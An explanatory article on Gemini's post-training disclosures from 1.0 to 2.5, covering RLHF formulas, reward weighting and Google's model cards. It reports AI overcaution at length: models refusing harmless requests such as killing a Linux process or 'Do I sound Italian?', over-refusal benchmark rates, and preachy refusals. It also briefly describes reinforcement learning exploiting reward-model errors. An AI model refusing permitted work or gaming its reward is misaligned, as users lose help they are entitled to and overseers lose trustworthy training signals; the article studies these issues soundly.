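# What Google's Gemini technical reports disclose about post-training, from 1.0 to 2.5

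## How post-training works and which documents describe it for Gemini

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google has released since December 2023. The models accept text, images, audio and video, and they run Google's Gemini chatbot as well as products that outside developers build. Like other large language models, they start with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of documents.

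After pre-training, a language model can predict text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it is awkward to use. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may reply with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it is only extending a pattern. Post-training covers all the training that follows, and it aims to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as its developer wants. How readily a chatbot refuses requests, and whether it lectures users, depends heavily on post-training.

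Google has described Gemini's post-training across several technical reports and model cards. Judging how much they disclose requires some idea of what post-training involves.

### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, sets out the classic three-stage recipe for post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to given prompts. For InstructGPT, hired labellers wrote the examples. The model assigns a probability to each token of the example response, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and training pushes those probabilities up by minimising this loss:

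$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the example response, which has $T$ tokens; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. The set of examples is $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. As Lambert points out, this is the pre-training loss except that the sum skips the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them.

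SFT needs somebody to write a good answer. Picking the better of two answers is usually easier, and reward modelling builds on that. A reward model (RM) is a model trained on human judgements that gives a response a score. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. (InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs.) In practice a reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The standard loss is

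$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $D$ now a set of comparisons. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that a gap between two scores becomes a probability that a rater prefers one response. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of two points gives 0.88. Only the gap matters: adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a single score means little on its own. Nor can the scores be much better than the judgements behind them, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

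In the last stage the model writes its own responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual objective has two parts, a reward to maximise and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

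$D$ is now a set of prompts without answers, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model in training produces the response. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, most often the model produced by SFT. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the responses that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

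The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is very good at exploiting the errors in that approximation. According to Lambert, when a run goes too far, the score typically keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. The model may learn to write long, confident answers that score well but aren't helpful, or to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

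The solution to the objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward much more influence. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The higher-scoring response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$.

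Developers have added to this recipe since 2022. They now also use verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a reward model scores the output, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct. Many also repeat the stages over several rounds.

All three formulas are textbook forms, and none of them appear in Google's reports on Gemini 1.0 and 2.5. The 2.5 report lists SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as stages, which places Gemini in this family of methods. But these names don't show which losses Google minimised, what value of $\beta$ it chose, or whether it used this particular penalty at all.

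### Helpful against harmless

Raters need to know what makes one response better than another, and two common criteria can conflict. Developers want a model to be helpful, meaning it does what the user asks, and harmless, meaning it does no damage in the process. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the example of an email request that touches on privacy, where one response supplies the information and the other refuses. Their reward model trained only on harmlessness judgements scores the refusal higher, treating the request as a privacy violation. The models trained only on helpfulness judgements or on both kinds score the informative response higher, but the one trained on both gives it a lower score than the helpfulness model does.

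Each reward model in this example correctly reproduces the judgements in its training data, and somebody had to decide the criteria for those judgements.

The two researchers trained 54 reward models to measure how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. On XSTest, a test set that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that merely look unsafe, the models trained only for harmlessness scored 98.7% where refusing was right and 5.8% where answering was right, so they preferred refusal almost regardless of the request. Models trained on both aims did not combine the strengths of those trained on one. Of the cases that at least one single-aim model got right, they also got right about 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. All the models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so the percentages may not carry over to models the size of Gemini.

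The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was familiar from working assistants, though. Anthropic researchers reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that some of their models became much less useful because training pushed too hard on harmlessness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on hostile prompts, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Another approach is to collect the two judgements separately. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the two rankings could disagree.

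An overly cautious model over-refuses, meaning that it declines requests it could have answered without breaking its developer's policy. Lambert reproduces a well-known case in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the chatbot declined, saying that harming living beings is wrong. He argues that RLHF as a technique is not to blame for such failures. He attributes the model's level of caution to the training methods together with the developer's guidelines for curating data, and partly to how the developer deployed the model. If he is right, a company's guidelines explain much more about its model's refusals than its use of RLHF, which explains very little.

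Anthropic responded to the evasiveness of its own models by writing the guidelines down and having a model apply them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts that invite harmful answers. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model at first recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer under a written principle, and its criticism is that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Told to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers fine-tune a model on these rewritten answers. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of responses under the written principles, and its choices replace human harmlessness labels in training the reward model, while the helpfulness labels still come from people. Crowdworkers judged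 the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both. The method is also more open, because anyone can read a list of roughly ten principles in plain language, but nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels. Models also do part of the judging in the "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" that Google lists for Gemini 2.5.

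### The documents

Google publishes two kinds of document about its models, and it explains the difference in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025). A model card gives essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. A technical report is closer to an academic paper. In order of model version, the documents that matter here are these:

- The Gemini 1.0 technical report, Google's *Gemini* (2023), came out on 6 December 2023.
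- Google later rewrote the 1.0 report, and the current text dates from 9 May 2025. It calls the chatbot "formerly known as Bard" and distinguishes models for Google's own apps from models for developers.
- The Gemini 1.5 technical report followed in 2024. Every statement about its contents here is second-hand and rests on other documents, chiefly Google's later ones.
- For Gemini 2.0 Google issued model cards, among them one for 2.0 Flash. The 2.0 models had no technical report of their own and share the one for 2.5.
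- Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April 2025, and Google updated it on 9 May. Cards for other 2.5 models followed, including the Flash-Lite card of 22 July.
- The technical report for the whole family, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), carries the date 17 June 2025. Google posted a revised version to the preprint server arXiv in July.

In the 2.5 Pro model card, Google promises one detailed technical report per model family, and for the 2.5 series only after general availability. People were therefore using 2.5 Pro for months before the report existed. For the first weeks they had no model card either. Fortune (2025) noted on 9 April that Google had called one "forthcoming" but had still not published it. The published card was six pages long, according to Fortune.

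These documents are hard to quote because Google revises them after publication. The current 1.0 report includes wording that Google's team wrote well after the launch, so a given sentence may not have been there in December 2023. The updated 2.5 Pro card no longer shows its April date. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, has a single column for the "published or updated date", so it doesn't show when an updated card first appeared. The two versions of the 2.5 report differ much less on post-training. In June Google wrote that 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash had both gained more than 120 points over their 1.5 predecessors on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but the same sentence gave Flash's gain as 111. Google corrected the claim to "more than 110" in July.

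### What a full disclosure would contain

An outsider would need several things from a model's developer to work out why the model refuses requests or lectures users, and other developers have published examples of each.

One is the data, meaning where the prompts and responses came from and how many there were at each stage. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. It also says that the prompts came from customers and labellers, and breaks down the reward-model prompts by type of task.

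The next item is the design of the reward, which consists of the loss, the size of the reward model, the strength of the drift penalty and, where several signals feed into one reward, their relative weights. The InstructGPT paper gives its formulas and explains why the team chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters.

A developer should also state its behaviour targets: what the model should do, what it must never produce, and which takes priority when the two conflict. OpenAI's researchers reported that they prioritised helpfulness during training, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation because those were what they really cared about. Anthropic's written principles are another way of making targets public.

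Rater guidelines are the written instructions that tell raters how to judge or write responses. They matter as much as the targets, because the targets reach the model through the raters' work. OpenAI printed its instructions for InstructGPT in an appendix, along with details of how it screened its team of about 40 contractors.

Finally, a report can give the measured effects of post-training, ideally for each stage separately. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and the researchers also tested a version trained with SFT alone, so readers can see what reinforcement learning added. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the company can tell which stage produced a given behaviour.

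This is a high bar by industry standards. Lambert observes that the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full training details. His fully open example is Tülu 3, a model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Its recipe used roughly a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

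## December 2023: the first Gemini 1.0 report

Google first publicly described how it post-trained Gemini in about two pages of a roughly 60-page report. An archived copy preserves the text of 6 December 2023. The description is under "Mitigations" in the chapter on responsible deployment, so it mostly covers how training made the model less harmful and more accurate, with little on how training made it better at writing or coding.

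Google calls the process "instruction tuning" and defines it as SFT plus RLHF with a reward model, so the term means much the same as post-training. In a footnote, Google promises more detail before the general release of Gemini Ultra, the largest model. At launch, the public could try only smaller models, mainly the mid-sized Gemini Pro.

### The training data

A post-training dataset mixes several kinds of example, such as creative writing, instructions with many conditions, and requests the model should refuse. Google chose the proportions by training smaller models on different mixtures, measuring helpfulness and harm, and looking for a good balance between them. This takes much less compute than running the same experiments on a model the size of Ultra, but a mixture that suits a small model could make a large one too cautious or too lax. Google reports that the results "generalize well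 to larger models", but it gives neither the proportions nor any measurements.

The proportions of the training mixture matter a lot. Anthropic's researchers had made their own models less evasive by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. Without Google's figures, outsiders had to guess at the mixture from the model's behaviour. Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, ran Gemini Pro on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and found that it chose the last option, D, far too often. The competing models spread their choices more evenly. The researchers suggest that Google had not tuned Gemini heavily on multiple-choice questions. That is a reasonable guess, but a breakdown of the training data would have shown whether it was right.

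Google also states that the quality of the data matters more than the quantity, especially for larger models. It cites Meta's Llama 2 report and a paper that, according to the bibliography, is about benchmark questions leaking into training data. The second paper has little to do with this claim, so Google may have meant a different paper from the same year by someone else named Zhou. Google doesn't explain what makes an example good, who judged the examples, or how many there were. It also doesn't describe the people who produced the data, beyond promising that they are paid at least a local living wage.

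The most specific remark about data is that Google found it "critical" to balance the reward model's training set between examples where the preferred response is "I cannot help with that" and examples where it is a helpful answer. If raters preferred the refusal every time a request sounded dangerous, the reward model could predict their choices by giving high scores to refusal wording, without assessing whether the request was harmful. Examples where raters preferred the helpful answer make this shortcut less accurate.

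The remedy works better if the helpful examples include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. A good answer to a request for a pasta recipe teaches the reward model nothing about such cases. Google doesn't say whether it included examples of this kind.

Over-refusal was a problem when Google wrote this. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that one configuration of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the paper's safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Such refusals can come from a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) as well as from training. A Mistral model fully refused only two of the safe prompts without a system prompt, but it refused 9.6% of them when a system prompt told it to be careful.

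### One reward from three scores

Google then describes the reward model in one sentence, saying it trained a "multi-headed" model using three scores, for helpfulness, factuality and safety, which it weighted and added together. Google left this sentence out when it later rewrote the report.

A multi-headed reward model has several output layers, called heads, on top of the same network, and each produces its own score. One head can score how helpful a response is and another how safe it is. As in *Safe RLHF*, the advantage is that raters can judge each quality separately and don't have to decide whether a safe refusal is better overall than a risky answer.

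Somebody still has to make that decision, because reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise. A weighted sum provides one:

$$R(x,y) = w_h\,r_h(x,y) + w_f\,r_f(x,y) + w_s\,r_s(x,y)$$

Here $r_h$, $r_f$ and $r_s$ are the helpfulness, factuality and safety scores of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the three $w$'s are the weights.

Google describes using this sum to train the reward model itself, but its wording leaves unclear where the sum enters. The most natural design is to train each head on its own judgements and add up the scores afterwards, during reinforcement learning. Google's description could mean at least two other things.

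Google may have put the combined score $R$ into the standard reward-model loss, which trains the reward model to give the preferred response a higher total score. If raters gave only one overall verdict per pair, the weights would then hardly matter, because training could cancel a halved weight by doubling that head's scores. Or Google may have computed a separate loss for each head and minimised a weighted sum. The weights would then determine how much each head's accuracy counts in training, and the trade-off between helpfulness and safety would depend on another rule that the report doesn't mention.

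If Google applies the sum during reinforcement learning, it can make Gemini more or less cautious by changing three numbers and repeating that stage, without collecting new human judgements or training a new reward model.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights can matter under this first reading. Suppose a user asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the model could either refuse or answer. The three heads score the two responses as follows.

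| Response | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The answer scores higher with the first set of weights, by 0.72 to 0.53, and the refusal scores higher with the second, by 0.80 to 0.54. The prompt, the responses and the raters' judgements are the same. If the factuality weight stays at 0.2, the preferred response changes when the safety weight passes about 0.43.

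Reinforcement learning can turn these modest gaps into large differences in how likely the model is to answer or refuse. If the two responses start out equally likely, the textbook RLHF objective with $\beta=0.1$ makes the answer about 7 times as likely as the refusal under the first set of weights, and the refusal about 13 times as likely as the answer under the second.

So whether the model answers this user depends on the weights, which Google has not published. An outsider would also need to know the scale of each head's scores, because with equal weights, a head whose scores vary twice as widely has twice the influence on the total.

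### Harm types and the content policy

To reduce harmful text, Google first listed about 20 types of harm. The report names only three: hate speech, medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. A separate passage lists five of the areas that Google's policies for the model cover (child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment) but doesn't connect them to the 20 types.

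Medical advice stands out in this list because people often ask chatbots about their health, and for good reasons, while few people have a good reason to ask for hate speech. If Google applied the category as broadly as it is worded, a sensible answer about a headache would count as a harm. Google later narrowed the wording to "ungrounded medical advice".

For each type, Google collected requests likely to draw out a harmful response. Policy experts and engineers wrote some by hand, and capable language models generated others from keywords on the topic. Google then ran the requests through Gemini, compared the responses side by side, and made new SFT examples showing the response it wanted in areas where the model did badly.

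Writing thousands of such responses by hand is slow, so Google relied heavily on a method "loosely inspired" by Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. It put variants of its own content policy into the prompt as "constitutions", in place of Anthropic's principles. If asked for a joke that demeans some nationality, for example, the model would revise its response to follow the hate speech policy. The model also chose between several candidate responses, and the chosen one became a training example. Both steps used what Google calls "zero-shot reasoning", the model's ability to apply the policy without first seeing worked examples.

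Google describes its model revising and choosing responses only as a way to produce SFT examples. Anthropic also used a model's choices to train its reward model, but Google doesn't say whether it did.

Anthropic also published its principles, whereas Google's report doesn't print the policy variants, so it is hard to tell how cautious the resulting examples were. A content policy is mainly a list of what a product must not produce. If the variants contained nothing else, they directed the model to remove anything risky from a response but not to keep the response useful. Google says it balanced harmlessness against helpfulness when it judged responses, but it doesn't say whether the variants required both.

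### Did helpfulness survive?

Google says the overall recipe mitigated "a majority of our identified text harm cases" in Gemini Pro "without any perceptible decrease on response helpfulness". This is the boldest claim in the account, but Google gives no figures for either the reduction in harm or the effect on helpfulness.

The first half is weak evidence even at face value, since a majority could be 51% or 95%. Google had also found the cases itself and made training examples for the areas where it found them, so success there reveals little about harmful requests that nobody at Google had thought of. Google had a better test. A group outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations" across Google's policies, using prompts that it kept strictly out of training. Google describes these evaluations in the report but gives no results.

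*From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, an outside comparison of several models from January 2024, rates Gemini Pro below GPT-4, and even below Llama 2, on the safety of its text. Gemini Pro only sometimes recognised a trap in a prompt and responded safely. It could also give accurate methods for synthesising chemical compounds. These findings don't contradict Google, because a model can still fail often after its developer has fixed most of the failures it knew about. In the rewritten report, Google named medical advice and harassment as areas that still needed work.

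The report's closest test of whether the safety recipe made Gemini Pro less helpful is a blind comparison with PaLM 2, Google's previous model. Raters preferred Gemini Pro 68.5% of the time for safety, 59.2% for following instructions and 65.0% for creative writing. This is some evidence against a large loss of helpfulness, because a badly over-cautious model would probably not have won on instructions. But the two models differ in everything from pre-training onwards, so a much stronger base model could have hidden a real loss. A direct test, which the report does not include, would compare two copies of Gemini Pro, one with the safety recipe and one without, on both ordinary requests and safe requests that look dangerous.

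The best outside evidence on over-refusal comes from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a language model write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded risky, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe. The researchers then picked about 1,000 hard prompts from the safe ones, each of which at least three leading models had refused.

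Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of these hard prompts, compared with 12.7% for a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96.0% for the largest Llama 2 model and 99.8% for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Gemini refused 26.7% of the prompts related to hate and 24.6% of those related to self-harm, but 4.0% of those related to privacy.

This fits Google's claim that helpfulness survived, but it could also mean that Gemini 1.0 Pro was lenient about requests in general. Across the 32 models in the study, those that refused few safe prompts also tended to refuse few harmful ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly). Cui and colleagues add that the later Gemini 1.5 models refused more safe prompts and were significantly safer, which implies that 1.0 Pro was comparatively lenient about harmful requests too. A lenient model will rarely over-refuse, however well or badly its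 developer balanced the training data. On this evidence, Google probably did avoid making Gemini 1.0 Pro evasive, but it is much less clear whether the recipe also made the model much safer.

User complaints can't settle the question either, because some refusals came from safety filters rather than training. The interface through which developers used Gemini Pro blocked some questions by default, but developers could switch the filters off. Akter and colleagues did so for their main results, and also tested the model with the filters on. With the filters on, Gemini Pro still responded to more than 95% of the questions in most of the exam's subjects, but to only 85% on moral scenarios and 28% on human sexuality.

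### Factuality

For factual accuracy, unlike for safety, Google published a comparison of the final Gemini Pro with a version that was instruction-tuned without any special work on factuality. That work used targeted SFT datasets and RLHF, and it aimed at three behaviours: getting facts right when the model has no source to consult, sticking to a source when the user supplies one, and admitting that it can't answer when a question has no answer, for example because it rests on a false premise. Google calls the third behaviour hedging.

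| Measure | Without factuality training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with factual errors | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Attribution to the supplied source | 40.2% | 59.7% |
| Correct hedging on unanswerable prompts | 0% | 69.3% |

Human annotators checked the responses for the first two measures, and an automatic test produced the third. Google doesn't state how many responses it tested, but the confidence intervals for the first two measures are about as wide as 3,000 and 1,800 responses would give, so the improvements are far too large to be chance. Google later revised some of the figures slightly.

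Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 1.0*, a blog post about the launch, doubted that the factuality work had been very successful, though he allowed that he might be misreading the numbers. His doubt is reasonable, since the final model still failed to hedge on about three in ten unanswerable prompts. But the improvement was large. General instruction tuning had produced no correct hedging in this test, so the behaviour came from the targeted training. Google did not test SFT and RLHF separately, so the table doesn't show which of them was responsible.

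Mowshowitz also expected the emphasis on unanswerable questions to make Gemini a killjoy, and the table can't rule that out. The hedging test contains only prompts where hedging is correct, so a model that hedged on everything would get a perfect score. A model can also avoid factual errors by declining to answer. Google didn't report how often the final model declined questions it could have answered correctly, which readers would need to know to check his prediction.

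## 2024 to April 2025: Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 and the move to model cards

In February 2024, less than three months after the first Gemini report, Google admitted that one of its Gemini products had become too cautious. It then released Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 and a preview of Gemini 2.5. By April 2025, its newest official documents on how it trained these models were model cards of about six pages each.

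### The February 2024 statement

The product was an image generator in the Gemini app, which Google had launched three weeks earlier. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and it refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Google paused the feature's ability to generate images of people while it worked on a fix.

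Raghavan's statement is weak evidence about how Google post-trained its language models. Google built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2, and Raghavan distinguishes the Gemini app from the company's underlying AI models. He doesn't explain which component refused the prompts, or whether "tuning" meant training, hidden instructions or something else. He also doesn't announce any change to the language models' training, so the statement can't explain how later versions behaved. It does show that Google already regarded needless refusals as a fault and could cause them unintentionally.

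### Gemini 1.5 at second hand

Everything here about the Gemini 1.5 technical report comes from other documents, mostly later ones from Google. Those documents mention the report only briefly, so they can't show what Google left out of it.

In the 2.5 report, Google describes its post-training data as similar to Gemini 1.5's: carefully vetted instructions paired with responses, human preference data, and examples of tool use. Google also says it trained the smaller 1.5 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that actually came next. A small model could learn a teacher's tendency to refuse requests this way, but only if the teacher had already been post-trained. Google discusses distillation alongside the models' architecture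 and doesn't specify what kind of teacher it used.

Google recalls that its factuality research for Gemini 1.5 concentrated on the model's own knowledge and on answers that stick to a supplied document. It had trained Gemini 1.0 for both of these behaviours and for a third, hedging on unanswerable questions, which it may well have kept working on.

Gemini 1.5 matters most in the later documents as a baseline, because Google reports the safety of its 2.0 and 2.5 models mainly as differences from two 1.5 models whose names end in "002". Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced these two for Google on 24 September 2024, in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, as updated versions of the 1.5 models released in May. They promised "less punting/fewer refusals" with no loosening of the content policies, and default answers about 5–20% shorter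 on tasks such as summarising. They gave no refusal rates and didn't explain how Google had achieved the change.

Google had already tried to make 1.5 Pro 002 more willing to answer before using it as a baseline for later models, so a comparison with the May version might look quite different.

Google also stopped applying its adjustable safety filters to the 002 models by default. Outside testers of Gemini 1.0 Pro had needed to switch the filters off themselves, so this change made it somewhat easier to trace refusals to training.

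Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) calls 1.5 Pro "a significant improvement" on 1.0 in how rarely it broke the content policies, but gives no figures. This is consistent with the finding of Cui and colleagues that the later models were safer.

### Gemini 2.0 without a report of its own

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 (Google, 2025) and made the model generally available on 5 February 2025 (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025). The model card is dated 15 April, about ten weeks later. The technical report covering 2.0 Flash, which is mainly about Gemini 2.5, followed on 17 June, more than four months after general availability.

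The delay follows from Google's rule of one technical report per model family and its broad definition of a family. Google describes 2.5 Pro in its first model card as the next iteration "in the Gemini 2.0 series", so the technical report on the 2.0 models was held until it could also cover their successors.

Gemini 2.0 Pro, the largest model Google offered under the 2.0 name, never got past the experimental stage, and Google DeepMind lists no model card for it. In the June report, Google describes it in one paragraph and refers readers to two blog posts.

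When Gemini 2.0 became generally available, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that the company had trained it using "new reinforcement learning techniques that use Gemini itself to critique its responses", according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini 2.0 is Now Generally Available*. He said the techniques led to more accurate feedback and better handling of sensitive prompts. The 1.0 report had described Google's model revising and choosing responses only to make SFT examples, but by 2.0 a Gemini model was also providing feedback during reinforcement learning.

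The model card for 2.0 Flash reduces all this to one of six entries in a list of safety measures, "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The other entries are SFT, two pre-training measures, the policies and desiderata, and product-level filters. Google doesn't explain in the card what a critic is or how its feedback is combined with human feedback.

In the card, Google is more candid about the results. It names over-refusal and tone as the model's main safety limitations, and admits that refusals can still sound "preachy". It gives "Do I sound Italian?" as an example of a question the model might wrongly refuse. Google doesn't explain why, but a model that has learned to avoid guessing people's ethnicity might well also refuse a harmless question about an accent.

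The scores in the card are much less informative than this example. Compared with 1.5 Pro 002, 2.0 Flash broke the content policies one percentage point less often on text prompts and 1.5 points more often on prompts with images. Its score for the tone of its refusals improved by 1.5 points, and its score for following instructions while remaining safe didn't change. Google gives no starting rates, so a fall of one point could mean that violations halved, from 2% to 1%, or barely changed, from 41% to 40%.

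No score in the card measures over-refusal separately, although Google names it as a main limitation. The unchanged instruction-following score also depends on the baseline. In the June report, Google compares 2.0 Flash with 1.5 Flash, and 2.0 Flash does clearly worse on helpfulness.

### One sentence about the data

Google describes the post-training data in a single sentence, which is identical in the cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. It lists four things:

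- "vetted instruction tuning data", which normally means prompts with example responses
- multimodal data with paired instructions and responses, so that a prompt may include an image or a recording
- human preference data
- tool-use data, which would show the model how to use tools such as a search engine.

This sentence shows that Google had some of each. The example responses presumably went into SFT and the preferences into a reward model. The sentence gives no amounts or proportions, such as the share of training examples that were refusals. It also doesn't specify whether people or models wrote the responses, whether any prompts came from Gemini's users, or what criteria a response had to meet to pass the vetting.

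The description is just as uninformative about change over time. In the June report, Google uses nearly the same words for the whole 2.0 and 2.5 family and likens the data to that of 1.5, but it also reports "significant advancements" in its post-training methods since 1.5. The same description therefore covers three generations of models that differ considerably in how readily they refuse requests. In the 1.0 report, Google at least explained how it chose its data mixture and why it balanced refusals against helpful answers.

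A second sentence in the cards covers data processing, which included removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality. Google doesn't specify whether it filtered the pre-training data, the post-training data or both. This matters for refusals because removing dangerous-sounding prompts from the post-training data would also remove the examples that teach a model which of those prompts it can safely answer.

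Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores AI developers on transparency, asked Google how it acquires its data. Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods" and then repeated the text of its model cards. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores the answer 0 and marks it "Not disclosed". That seems fair, because the answer lists the kinds of data Google has but doesn't explain how Google got them.

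### Gemini 2.5 Pro comes out before its card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March 2025 without a model card. A writer for the newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Google didn't mention safety in its announcement.

The critics based their case on promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, it had agreed to publish reports on all significant new models more powerful than the industry's current best. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) argued that 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, and Google was advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

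Google first replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release, including with assurance evaluations, and that documentation would follow. When the model card came out two weeks later, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the release, or even by the time the card came out, but thought it might instead now be holding back results until a model reached all its users. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

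The card contained the standard sentence on data, the same list of safety measures as the 2.0 Flash card, benchmark results and five automated safety scores. Google again named over-refusal and preachy refusals as the main safety limitations. It said it had done red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and tests for dangerous capabilities before release, which contradicts Bankston's first suspicion. But it published no results from either, and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities would follow soon.

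Google added those capability results to the card on 9 May. The March model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, although Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The April card had given no indication of this.

The update also listed six kinds of content that Gemini should not produce, among them hate speech, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. The medical category is much narrower than the one in the 1.0 report, which listed "medical advice" as a type of harm without qualification. The update mentioned the desiderata, Google's statements of what the model should do, but still did not spell them out, so readers could not see the standard of helpfulness that the model failed to meet when it over-refused.

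Google also replaced its safety scores in May. The updated card covers both the March model and a newer version from May, so readers can see how the March model's scores changed. All figures are percentage-point differences from 1.5 Pro 002. Negative numbers are better for violations, and positive numbers are better for tone and instructions.

| Automated test | March model, April card | March model, May card | May model, May card |
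|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
| Policy violations, multiple languages | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Policy violations, images | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

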